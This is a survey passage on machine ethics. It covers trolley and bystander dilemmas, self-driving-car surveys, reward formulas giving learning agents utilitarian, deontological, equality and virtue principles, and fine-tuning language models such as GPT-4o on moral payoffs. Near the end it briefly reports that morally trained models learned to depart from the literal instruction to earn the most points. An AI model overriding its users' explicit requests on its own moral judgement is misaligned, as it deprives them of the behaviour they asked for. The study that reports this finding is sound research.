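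Maximin favors neither option because somebody dies whatever the bystander does, so the worst-off person fares equally badly. The doctrine of double effect comes closest to the common reaction. It permits an act that is not bad in itself if the good result is intended, the harm is not the means to it, and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. The doctrine separates the two cases because the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, while the death of the worker on the side track plays no part in stopping it.

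Woodgate and Ajmeri describe three ways in which applying principles can lead to an ethical dilemma: a principle gives an unfair result, does not support one action over another, or conflicts with another principle. The trolley cases contain all three. Under utilitarianism, the bystander should push the man; maximin does not favor either action; and utilitarianism and "do no harm" give conflicting answers about the switch. This definition is broader than the philosophers' because it would also count a tie between two equally good options. It applies equally to choices by one agent or several.

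The trolley problem is non-social in the sense used here, even though it involves a group of people. The bystander doesn't have to predict what anyone else will choose, and the choice is hard even if the workers share the same values.

A one-agent dilemma can still become a dispute among several parties when a designer must decide which principle to program. Woodgate and Ajmeri report three approaches from the philosopher Pamela Robinson. Designers could look for a theory that they think true or that people could agree on, compromise through something like a vote, or treat people's disagreement as evidence about what is right. The second approach turns the dilemma into a problem of combining preferences, like choosing a shared heating schedule.

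### Four points of comparison

A non-social dilemma differs both from the games and from the multiple-user cases:

| | Social dilemma | Multiple-user social dilemma | Non-social dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | each player separately | often one system for all its users | one agent |
| **Source of the conflict** | a player's own gain conflicts with the group's | users' values, preferences or norms conflict | one agent's duties or principles conflict |
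| **What counts as a solution** | players reach and keep to an outcome they all prefer to mutual defection | a decision that the system can justify to those who lose by it | a defensible choice, perhaps with an apology or compensation |
| **What an experiment typically measures** | cooperation, total reward, equality | satisfaction, acceptability, the position of the worst-off | agreement with a principle or with human judgements |

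Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, because players can respond to what happened before. Repeating the trolley problem wouldn't make the choice easier, because the trolley's path doesn't depend on earlier choices and the five workers can't reciprocate. An enforceable contract could bind two prisoners to silence, but for Sartre's student it would only add a third obligation to the two that already conflict.

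The measures used for social and non-social dilemmas are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed experiments published before January 2024 and found that few research teams used the same test settings. The only type of example that had been widely adopted was the fair sharing of resources among several agents, which researchers scored by whether the community could support all its members. This score can be applied to a group even if no one in it is tempted to defect. A single controller that divided water fairly among several villages could score as well as villages that each restrained their own use.

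Another common test places an agent in a grid with forbidden squares. Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see many of these tests as specifically about ethics. A forbidden square can stand for a moral rule, but an agent that can walk around it faces no dilemma. The researchers who ran these tests also usually compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics, which doesn't show how moral theories compare with each other.

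### One agent with several users

A smart-home agent that chooses a heating schedule makes the decision alone, like the bystander in the trolley problem, but the decision is difficult because the residents have different values. This dilemma is non-social if we classify dilemmas by who decides, but social if we classify them by the source of the conflict. The source of the conflict is more useful to a designer because it indicates what information the system needs. The bystander can safely assume that all the workers want to live, whereas the smart-home agent has to ask the residents what they want, and they may exaggerate.

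A case from Belloni and colleagues can combine social and non-social dilemmas in another way. Three people's software assistants are trying to schedule a meeting. One person is busy at a certain hour and is willing to tell one colleague why, but not the other. That person's assistant has to keep the reason secret while helping the group agree on a time. If the assistant may not lie, its own duties conflict, and if the group needs the information to reach an agreement, there is also a conflict among the users. Letting the assistant say only "unavailable" might resolve both conflicts, but a better rule for weighing the three users' preferred times would not remove the incentive to lie.

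### Bystanders at a pond

In Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, a lone passer-by has an easy choice. They should wade in, because a life matters more than muddy clothes. If several people are present and one rescuer is enough, they face a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants the child to live but each would rather someone else went in.

Suppose there are N bystanders, the child's survival is worth b to each, and wading in costs the rescuer c. If each person waits with probability q, the others all wait with probability qᴺ⁻¹. Waiting therefore has an expected payoff of b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹), while wading in gives b − c. The two are equal when

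qᴺ⁻¹ = c/b

If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike gives these results:

| Bystanders | Chance that a given person waits | Chance that nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

The child is less likely to survive with ten bystanders than with two, even though each bystander cares about the child just as much. The game's payoffs represent only the bystanders' interests. The child has the most to lose but makes no choice in the game.

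With several passers-by, each has to predict whether someone else will save the child, which the lone passer-by never had to do. The moral problem is arguably still the same, because anyone who can easily save the child should do so if nobody else will. If one person goes in, the others may reasonably stay out of the water, but if nobody does, each of them has failed to do something they could have done.

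The difference matters when designing artificial rescuers. A designer who rewards each agent for entering the water may send all ten in at once. Rewarding every agent when the child survives gives each a reason to wait for another to act. The designer could instead assign the rescue to the nearest agent, with a second ready in case the first fails. This would settle who should act without changing how much any agent values the child's life.

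### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car that must either hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger seems to present a trolley problem. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) used six online surveys of 1,928 participants in the United States to show that buying such a car raises a different problem.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many lives would be saved. In another survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. When participants imagined themselves in the car with someone they knew, they still considered the car that minimised deaths more moral, but they preferred to buy one that protected its passengers.

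Bonnefon and colleagues also asked about laws requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. They warned that a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it put people off self-driving cars that were safer overall.

A simple model explains how people could approve of one car and want another. Suppose everyone in a large town both rides in a car and walks, and every car is equally likely to meet a case in which either its one passenger or ten pedestrians must die. If that likelihood counts as one unit of risk, a person's own risk of death is as follows:

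| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car minimises deaths** | 1 | 11 |
| **Own car protects its passenger** | 0 | 10 |

Each person can lower their own risk by 1 if they choose a car that protects them, whatever others buy. But if everyone does so, each person's risk is 10 instead of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and someone in it can sincerely approve of the other kind of car even though they would rather not buy it.

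The surveys don't show how people would behave in this game, because participants rated imaginary cars and spent no money. The model also assumes that everyone rides and walks equally. A person who can't afford a car isn't choosing which one to buy, so they face no temptation, but their risk still depends on other people's choices. They face 10 units of risk if others' cars protect their passengers and none if those cars minimise deaths.

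Similar reasoning can apply to the trolley problem. If six workers didn't know which of them would be on the side track, a rule to turn the trolley would give each a five-in-six chance of survival instead of one in six. All six would have reason to accept the rule, although the worker who ended up alone would later want an exception. A critic can reply that the same argument supports a rule to push someone off the footbridge. Anyone who thinks that rule is wrong must hold that an advance agreement in everyone's interest doesn't settle what people may do to one another.

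A crash can also become a game. In one of Belloni and colleagues' cases, an oncoming car suddenly drives at an autonomous vehicle, which can stay in its lane or swerve and risk hitting someone else. If the autonomous vehicle stays, the other car causes the accident, but if it swerves, it may be responsible. Comparing expected deaths leaves out this difference in responsibility. If the oncoming car can also steer away, the right move depends on what its driver or software will do, because the cars will still collide if both swerve to the same side of the road.

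### Is ethics always about several agents?

Some researchers object to studying one-agent dilemmas in isolation. In *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh calls ethics "an inherently multiagent concern". He argues that AI researchers concentrate on how one central machine, such as a prediction program or a self-driving car, should treat people, and so overlook who owns the machine, who has power over whom, and who must answer for the outcome.

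Singh gives the example of a cigarette vending machine in Valencia that short people find hard to reach. Its height may help to keep children from buying cigarettes, but an engineer who examined only the machine might report a design fault. To judge the design, the engineer has to know who uses the machine and what they use it for.

Accountability, on this view, also requires at least two parties, because one has to call the other to account. Suppose X is meant to arrive before Y. If the software makes any other order impossible, nobody is accountable to anyone for following it. If X has instead promised Z to arrive before Y, Z can ask for an explanation when X is late, and X may have a good reason. Singh therefore prefers norms that agents can break, since some violations are desirable, such as a driver crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through.

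Singh also wants systems that prevent as many dilemmas as possible, which resembles Marcus's advice about institutions. For example, a railway company does more good by fitting better brakes and keeping workers off live tracks than by perfecting its rules for choosing whom a train should hit.

The reply is that brakes sometimes fail, and then somebody still has to choose. Better institutions make such choices rarer but don't provide a way to make them. Designing the institution also raises similar questions, because money spent on brakes can't be spent on fences at stations. If the system's norms conflict, an agent that respects all of them will have two incompatible duties, like Sartre's student.

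Part of the disagreement comes from the word "multiagent". Ethics usually concerns more than one party, but a party can be affected by a decision without making one. In the trolley problem, several people are at risk but only one person chooses. A castaway deciding whether to torture an animal faces a moral question even though there is no second agent to bargain with or answer to. Singh's argument is therefore a good reason to study institutions and relationships as well as individual choices.

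### Testing a language model on one-agent dilemmas

Many tests of language models pose this kind of individual choice. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) asked whether a model trained to follow one moral theory would apply it to dilemmas it had not seen in training. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas that human annotators had found ambiguous. They then had Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, reason through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and treated its choices as the correct answers for each theory.

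In one example, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. According to the labels, a utilitarian would kill the enemy, while a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would refuse. In another example, a police officer faces an armed man who is threatening to kill his victim and won't drop his weapon, and all three would shoot the man.

An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 others for testing. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, for each theory. A copy gained 3 points for choosing the action that matched its theory, and lost 1 for choosing the other action or 3 for an unclear answer. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. The test instructions did not mention any theory.

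| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training for virtue ethics never raised the virtue score above its starting point. The other two results are evidence that 119 examples can change a model's choices in new dilemmas of the same format. They are weaker evidence that the model understands a theory, because it was matching another model's interpretation of that theory. An and Du also reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas during training. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through and then declined.

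The formula scores the three theories relative to one another, makes the scores add up to 1, and can greatly enlarge small differences, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. If An and Du used the same formula settings throughout, the untrained model's apparent preference for virtue ethics corresponds to a gap of at most about 25 percentage points in how often its choices matched the labels.

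The test can't show how the model would treat someone who responds to its choices. The description states what the wounded enemy will do next, and the story ends with the soldier's decision. In a longer conflict, killing the wounded might lead the other side to do the same, while sparing them might encourage restraint. A utilitarian would have to consider those reactions and might reach the opposite verdict.

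The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has the same complication. In a single round, cooperating always raises the players' combined payoff by 1, from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 4 to 5 against a defector. A utilitarian who looks only at that round therefore cooperates whatever the partner does. But if a selfish partner keeps defecting, the total stays at 5 in every round. Retaliating once would lower the total to 4 for that round, but would raise it to 6 in every later round if it persuaded the partner to cooperate from then on. Whether a utilitarian should retaliate depends on how the partner would react, and a dilemma with no partner cannot test whether a model considers this.

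## What happens when learning agents are given moral principles?

Repeated games, unlike one-agent dilemmas, let researchers pair a learning agent that has a moral principle with a partner that follows a different one and see how they affect each other. Researchers usually give an agent its principle by changing what it learns from. A selfish agent learns from the game's payoffs, while a moral agent playing the same game learns from an intrinsic reward, a number that the designer calculates from a moral rule and uses in place of the payoff.

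### From moral theories to formulas

Tennant and colleagues defined five moral agents this way in their 2023 study. In the formulas below, r is the agent's own payoff in a round and o is the other player's.

- **Utilitarian:** r + o.
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Equality:** 1 − |r − o| / (r + o).
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
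- **Mixed:** β × (equality reward) + (1 − β) × (kindness reward), with the kindness reward rescaled to 1 or 0. In the main experiments β was 0.5.

The researchers chose 5 because it is close to the highest payoff in any of their games. The equality and kindness agents each have a single virtue. The mixed agent is meant to be closer to virtue ethics, in which a good person has several virtues.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rewards work out as follows:

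| Agent's action, partner's action | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Cooperating is the dominant action for the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents, but not for the equality agent, which gets 1 for either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The equality agent does best by matching its partner, so it should cooperate only if its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

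The deontological reward depends on the previous round, so it doesn't fit in the table. If the partner has just cooperated, the agent gets −5 for defecting. If the partner has just defected, the agent gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no immediate reason to retaliate or to forgive.

### Who exploits whom

Tennant and colleagues tested every pairing of the selfish agent and the five moral agents in the prisoner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each agent used Q-learning and could see what both players had done in the previous round. A pair played 10,000 rounds, acting at random to begin with and less and less randomly as the rounds went on. The researchers ran each pairing 100 times and recorded the actions in the final round. In the prisoner's dilemma the results were these:

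| | Against a selfish agent | Against an equality agent | Against a utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent** | both defect | both defect | exploits its partner in every run |
| **Equality agent** | both defect | both defect in 50% of runs | exploits its partner in 15–20% of runs |
| **Any of the other four** | cooperates and loses out in every run | cooperates, and loses out in 15–20% of runs | both cooperate |

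The four cooperative agents did very well with one another but very badly against the selfish agent, which got 4 while they got 1. They didn't learn to protect themselves because their rewards gave them little or no incentive to. Against a defector, the utilitarian agent gets a reward of 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, even though cooperating lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1. The kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating with anyone, so its losses never affect its reward. The deontological agent defected in about half the runs against a fixed program that always defects, as one would expect from an agent that is indifferent between the two actions.

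The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent, so adding equality to kindness gave it no protection. In a single-round calculation, equality outweighs kindness against a defector once β is above 0.625, but in the experiments the mixed agent became defensive only above 0.8, where it was essentially an equality agent.

The equality agents produced less equality than the other moral agents. Some exploited cooperative partners, which gave both players unequal payoffs and the equality agent a low reward. Tennant and colleagues traced this to unfinished learning. When they extended the game to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent became fully cooperative in all 100 runs. The reward formula predicts cooperation against a partner that always cooperates, but it doesn't explain why two equality agents would settle on cooperation, since they would get the same reward if they both defected.

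Selfish agents cooperated more in the other two games. In the volunteer's dilemma, they reached mutual cooperation with each other in 21% of runs. They reached it with the four cooperative agents in over 40% of runs but exploited them in more than half. In the stag hunt, they reached mutual cooperation with the same four in over 55% of runs and exploited them in up to 43%.

Greed can't explain exploitation in the stag hunt, because an agent gains nothing by hunting the hare while its partner hunts the stag. Early experience is a more likely cause. While the partner is acting at random, both choices give an average reward of 3, so a selfish agent has no reason to prefer the stag. The selfish agent did learn to cooperate against a program that cooperated from the start.

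Even a moral reward that always favours cooperation doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate. In a further test, agents acted randomly only 5% of the time from the beginning. Pairs of utilitarian agents then ended up in each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of runs, because they kept doing whatever had happened to work early on. The deontological and kindness agents cooperated under both settings.

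### Is this really Kant or Aristotle?

A philosopher might object that these agents have little to do with the theories named. Kant thought that an action has moral worth only if it is done from duty, but the deontological agent avoids a penalty just as a selfish agent avoids a low payoff. Kant also asked whether everyone could act on the same principle, which the formula doesn't test. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person needs judgement about whom to help, when, and how much, but the kindness agent gets the same 5 points for helping a friend as for giving in to a bully.

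Tennant and colleagues accept that their agents have "very simplified forms of ethical systems", and defend them as a starting point for more complex ones. That seems fair if the results are taken as findings about particular rules. For example, the experiment shows that an agent rewarded for every cooperative act may let others exploit it indefinitely. This is useful to a designer considering such a reward, whether or not the agent is kind in Aristotle's sense.

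The results can't be used to rank the moral theories. An observer also couldn't infer an agent's principles from its cooperation alone, because the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents all cooperated with one another in every run despite having four different rewards.

### When agents choose their partners

In most societies people have some choice about whom they deal with, which ought to help those who cooperate. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested this with groups of 16 learning agents. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw what all the others had done in their latest games, picked a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

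The groups contained selfish agents, four moral types (utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness) and four antisocial types with the opposite aims. For example, an anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimize the total payoff, and an aggressive agent gets a reward whenever it defects. The researchers compared nine groups, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types.

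The groups with a utilitarian or kindness majority cooperated most, with about 70% of agents cooperating by the end. In both groups, 11 of the 16 agents (69%) had prosocial rewards, so the overall rate is roughly what we would see if the prosocial agents cooperated and hardly any others did. Selfish agents mostly defected in these groups, as they did in nearly every group.

They cooperated most in the group with an equality majority, nearly 40% of the time, which was about as often as the equality agents did. This group also had the most equal payoffs, but its agents achieved equality through mutual defection as often as through mutual cooperation.

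In the group with a deontological majority, the deontological agents cooperated almost all the time, but the overall cooperation rate was only about 60%. The deontological agents had learned to choose partners that had just defected, mainly the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which then exploited them.

This follows from the way the norm is written, because an agent can break it only by defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. All the agents in the study made a random move in 5% of games, and half of those moves were defections. A deontological agent would therefore lose an average of 5 × 0.025, or 0.125, per game through accidental violations with a cooperative partner, and nothing with one that had just defected.

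Deontological agents ended up with the lowest game payoffs of any type, but often with high moral rewards. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially large payoffs in the group where deontological agents were the majority. Critics of rule-based ethics sometimes complain that it puts the agent's innocence ahead of other people's welfare, which is a recognisable failing in humans too. A defender can reply that any sensible duty not to betray people would come with a duty not to reward those who do, which the designers had left out.

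### Disliking inequality

Some earlier work gave agents a social preference instead of a moral theory. Hughes and colleagues' 2018 study of Cleanup and Harvest used inequity aversion, an idea from economics, in which an agent dislikes having less than others and, to a different degree, having more. As Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write it, the agent's new reward is

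r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward at the current step and N is the number of players. The e terms are running totals of each player's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The formula uses them because players in a long game collect apples at different moments. The weight α measures something like envy and β something like guilt, although this β is unrelated to the β in the mixed agent's formula.

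In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4 − 3β and cooperating with one is worth 3. If β is more than a third, the agent does better to cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 − 3α and defecting is worth 2, so the agent defects. Enough guilt therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Two such agents can still get stuck in mutual defection, and envy makes them more reluctant to risk cooperating.

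Tennant and colleagues (2023) note that the prosocial agents in Hughes and colleagues' work were exploited when they met other types of agent. Going by the single-round arithmetic, this shouldn't happen to an agent that can tell what its partner is about to do. In Harvest, though, an agent sees only part of the orchard and may find out too late what others are doing.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) instead combines fairness with altruism. To see why this might help, consider a simple version in which an agent adds *a* times its partner's payoff to its own and subtracts *b* times the gap between their payoffs. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator if 2*a* + 3*b* > 1, and by cooperating with a defector if 2*a* − 3*b* > 1.

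With altruism (a) alone, the agent cooperates only if a is above 0.5, and then it cooperates with defectors too. If altruism and dislike of inequality (b) are both set to 0.25, it cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Together, the two motives give it enough reason to cooperate, and dislike of inequality also protects it from exploitation.

### When the players are not alike

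All these formulas treat a difference in payoffs as a sign that somebody has behaved badly or been treated badly. Demir and colleagues point out that this is a mistake when the players differ in ability or position. In their example, two prisoners face the usual choice, but one has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers:

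| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner still saves one year by defecting, so the dilemma is the same for both. But if both cooperate, the second prisoner serves five years more than the first. An agent with an envy weight of α in the second prisoner's position has two reasons to defect, because defecting shortens its sentence by a year and narrows the gap from five years to two. The reward was meant to encourage cooperation, but it raises this agent's temptation to defect from 1 to 1 + 3α.

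Demir and colleagues address this by measuring each agent's payoff against its own range of outcomes. They subtract the agent's lowest possible payoff from the payoff it receives, then divide by the difference between its highest and lowest. In the example, mutual cooperation then counts as 0.67 for both prisoners and mutual defection as 0.33, so neither has anything to envy if both cooperate. In longer games, where the designer may not know the range in advance, the method uses the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far in the episode.

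They also gave agents with more influence on the environment a stronger social motive, modelled on a tax system in which people who can afford to pay more do so. They let agents rely on local feedback, so no agent needed to know everybody's rewards. In their unequal versions of the standard games, cooperation emerged faster with these methods than with existing ones, and local feedback worked about as well as full information.

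Adjusting for each agent's range removes a misleading signal, but it can also hide a real injustice. After the adjustment, the second prisoner's five extra years no longer count. That may satisfy someone who thinks the earlier conviction was deserved, but if the extra years came from a disability or a biased court, a fair agent ought to notice the gap. The running range has a similar weakness, since an agent that has never had much will have a low maximum and may appear to be doing well. The method is therefore good at detecting who is cooperating, but it can't determine whether the players' starting positions are fair.

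### Total welfare or the worst-off

Another way to make an agent fair is to reward it for the lowest payoff in the group, following the maximin principle. Applied directly to the prisoner's dilemma, this gives the agent 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 when either player exploits the other. The agent does better by cooperating if there is more than a one-in-three chance that its partner will cooperate. Unlike the equality agent, it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and unlike the utilitarian agent, it won't let a defector exploit it, because that would make it the worst-off player.

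The difference is clearer in a larger group. In the four-player public goods game with 10 tokens each, every contribution adds 10 to the group's total, so a utilitarian agent always contributes. A maximin agent contributes only if it expects at least one other player to do so, because its contribution then raises the lowest payoff by 5. If it contributed alone, the lowest payoff would fall from 10 to 5. A utilitarian agent can therefore start cooperation even when nobody else is willing, but it takes a loss if it is the only contributor. Maximin agents avoid that loss, but they may all contribute nothing because each expects the others not to contribute.

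*Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) describes agents that learn norms while applying maximin, the principle of doing the best for whoever is worst off. The method, called RAWL·E after John Rawls, is meant to stop exploitative norms from emerging among self-interested agents. In a simulated berry harvest, groups of these agents had fairer outcomes, higher total welfare and more cooperative norms than groups that did not use maximin.

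Woodgate also describes PriENE, a design in which agents combine several principles before acting. In the berry harvest, groups of PriENE agents were fairer and used the berries more sustainably than groups whose agents followed a single principle. Woodgate found that different ways of combining the principles suited different situations, so a designer still has to choose among them. Both results come from groups in which all agents have the same kind of ethics, whereas Tennant and colleagues' agents had problems mainly when they met agents with different ethics.

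### Virtuous agents on five islands

Virtue ethics is harder to program than the other theories because it starts from character instead of actions. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, the philosopher Stenseke (2022) attempted to program it in a simulation called BridgeWorld. A hundred agents live on a central island and must cross bridges to four other islands to find food. On each outward trip, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, and it can survive only if another agent risks its own life to save it. Agents can also ask each other for food or for directions to it.

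Each agent has three virtues, each represented by a number between −1 and +1. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceit to truthfulness. For instance, an agent shares its food if its generosity is above 0, and attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current. After each response, the agent strengthens or weakens the relevant virtue depending on whether the result served its idea of a good life.

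Stenseke compared three such ideas. Some agents cared only about themselves, some sought praise and avoided blame, and some had a mixture of selfish and selfless aims. Agents in a baseline group did not learn at all, although their virtues changed over the generations because the dead were replaced by children of the survivors. In some experiments, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same aims, which Stenseke calls a moral exemplar. The table gives the average death rate over ten experiments, on a scale where lower is better:

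| Agents | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Seeking praise | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The death rate was about 65% higher among selfish agents than among those with mixed aims. Praise-seekers did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, because praise encouraged them to attempt hopeless rescues and give away food they needed. The selfish group did much worse when its members copied the most successful agents, because the agents they copied were the ones who had succeeded at being selfish.

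Stenseke's design could be called consequentialist, since the agents adjust their virtues according to results. Stenseke replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces the action. That is true of BridgeWorld, but also of Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent, which learns from outcomes and then acts on the habits it has formed. Stenseke's design is distinctive because it organises the habits into traits that a person can identify and name. An observer can see that an agent has become reckless, for example, which would be hard to tell from a table of Q-values.

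Stenseke acknowledges that the death rate is a crude utilitarian measure that leaves out values such as respect and justice. Each group also contained only one kind of agent, so the experiments can't show whether the virtuous agents would survive among selfish ones.

### Moral rewards for language models

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses the rewards that Tennant and colleagues wrote for simple learners to fine-tune, or further train, Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model with about two billion parameters. The more common approach infers values from people's ratings of a model's answers. Tennant and colleagues argue that an explicit reward formula is cheaper and lets others see which values the designers chose.

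Each prompt gave the model a payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma and the moves from the previous round, then told it to choose "action1" or "action2". The prompt never named the game or used the words "cooperate" and "defect", so that the model would not simply repeat something it had read. Its opponent was either a second copy of the model that was also learning, or tit for tat, a program that copies the other player's last move. Against tit for tat, the results were as follows:

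| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | to defect |
| −3 for defecting against a cooperator | almost never to defect against a cooperator, and to cooperate in general |
| The two players' total payoff | to cooperate |
| Its own payoff, with the same −3 penalty | to avoid defecting against a cooperator, while cooperating about half the time overall |

The selfish model did not play very well, even measured by its own payoff. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that keeps cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent gets 3 per round, while one that keeps defecting soon gets only 1. The training probably rewarded each answer based on that round alone, which would not have taught the model to account for later rounds.

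Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on their own payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. These models partly unlearned their selfish strategy during training, and in later tests they behaved much like models trained only on moral rewards. The researchers had prompted the models to choose the action that would earn the most points, so every morally trained model had learned to depart from the literal request. A designer may want this when a request is harmful, but the person making the request may disagree.

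To find out what the models had learned, the researchers tested them on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, with new labels for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model followed its norm in all five games. It almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and it mostly defected against one that had just defected, which the norm allowed.

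The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, whatever the game. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, but badly in a game designed so that the players get the highest total by defecting. The model had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise total welfare. Cooperating does maximise total welfare in the prisoner's dilemma, so training on that game alone could not have taught the model the difference.

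A further test kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, and the model's behaviour changed. The model had learned a meaning for each label during training and could not infer from the payoff table that the meanings were now reversed. Some of its apparent morality was therefore a habit of choosing a particular word. These results come from one very small model, and a larger one might use the table more reliably.

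### Teaching GPT-4o to be selfish or Kantian

Economists have a formula that comes closer to Kant's question about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, it defines an agent called *homo moralis*:

utility = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff) + κ × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

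With κ at 0, the agent is purely selfish. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting against one is worth 4 − 2κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 + 2κ and defecting is worth 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases when κ is above 0.5. The formula captures the idea that nobody should make an exception for themselves, although Kant asked whether a principle could be willed as a universal law, not what payoff it would bring.

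Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one with κ at 0 and the other with κ at 0.5. They trained each copy on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had cooperated at a high rate whether the prompt told it to be selfish or moral. The human figures below come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

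| | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish copy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kantian copy | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The Kantian copy cooperated much less in one version of the game, where the payoffs were 90, 45, 15 and 10. After its partner had cooperated, it cooperated only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. This counts in favour of the training, because cooperation was no longer the best rule for everyone to follow. Mutual cooperation gives each player 45 in that version, while a player who exploits others half the time and is exploited the other half averages 50.

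The selfish copy mistakenly cooperated every time it moved first, even though by its own estimate of how others behave it could expect about 28 points for cooperating and 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples included too many cases in which cooperating first was the right answer.

The researchers then tested both copies on two games not used in training. In the trust game, one player can give money to another, who receives an increased amount and may return some of it or keep it all. The Kantian copy invested in 99% of cases and returned money in 88%. The selfish copy returned money in 55% of cases, although keeping it all always paid more.

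The training carried over less well to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can accept or reject an unequal offer. If the second player rejects it, both get 10. By the formula, both copies should accept 15 points rather than 10. The selfish copy never did, and the Kantian copy did in 2% of sessions, compared with 54% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning and 81% for people. The Kantian copy also always proposed an equal split, whereas Lu and colleagues say that a true *homo moralis* would propose an unequal one and accept any offer. The Kantian copy's behaviour looks more like an ordinary sense of fairness than like the theory in the training examples.

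Lu and colleagues also had the copies set prices as rival sellers. When the instructions encouraged high prices, the Kantian copy raised its prices least, and when they encouraged competition, it priced below the competitive level. This was good for buyers, but under the formula, a seller who asks what would happen if the other seller did the same should favour high prices, since both would earn more. The formula doesn't include buyers' losses. Training on 400 examples of one theory may have made the model behave more ethically in this market by drawing on what it already associated with moral behaviour, rather than on the theory itself.

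## Do language-model agents act morally in social dilemmas?

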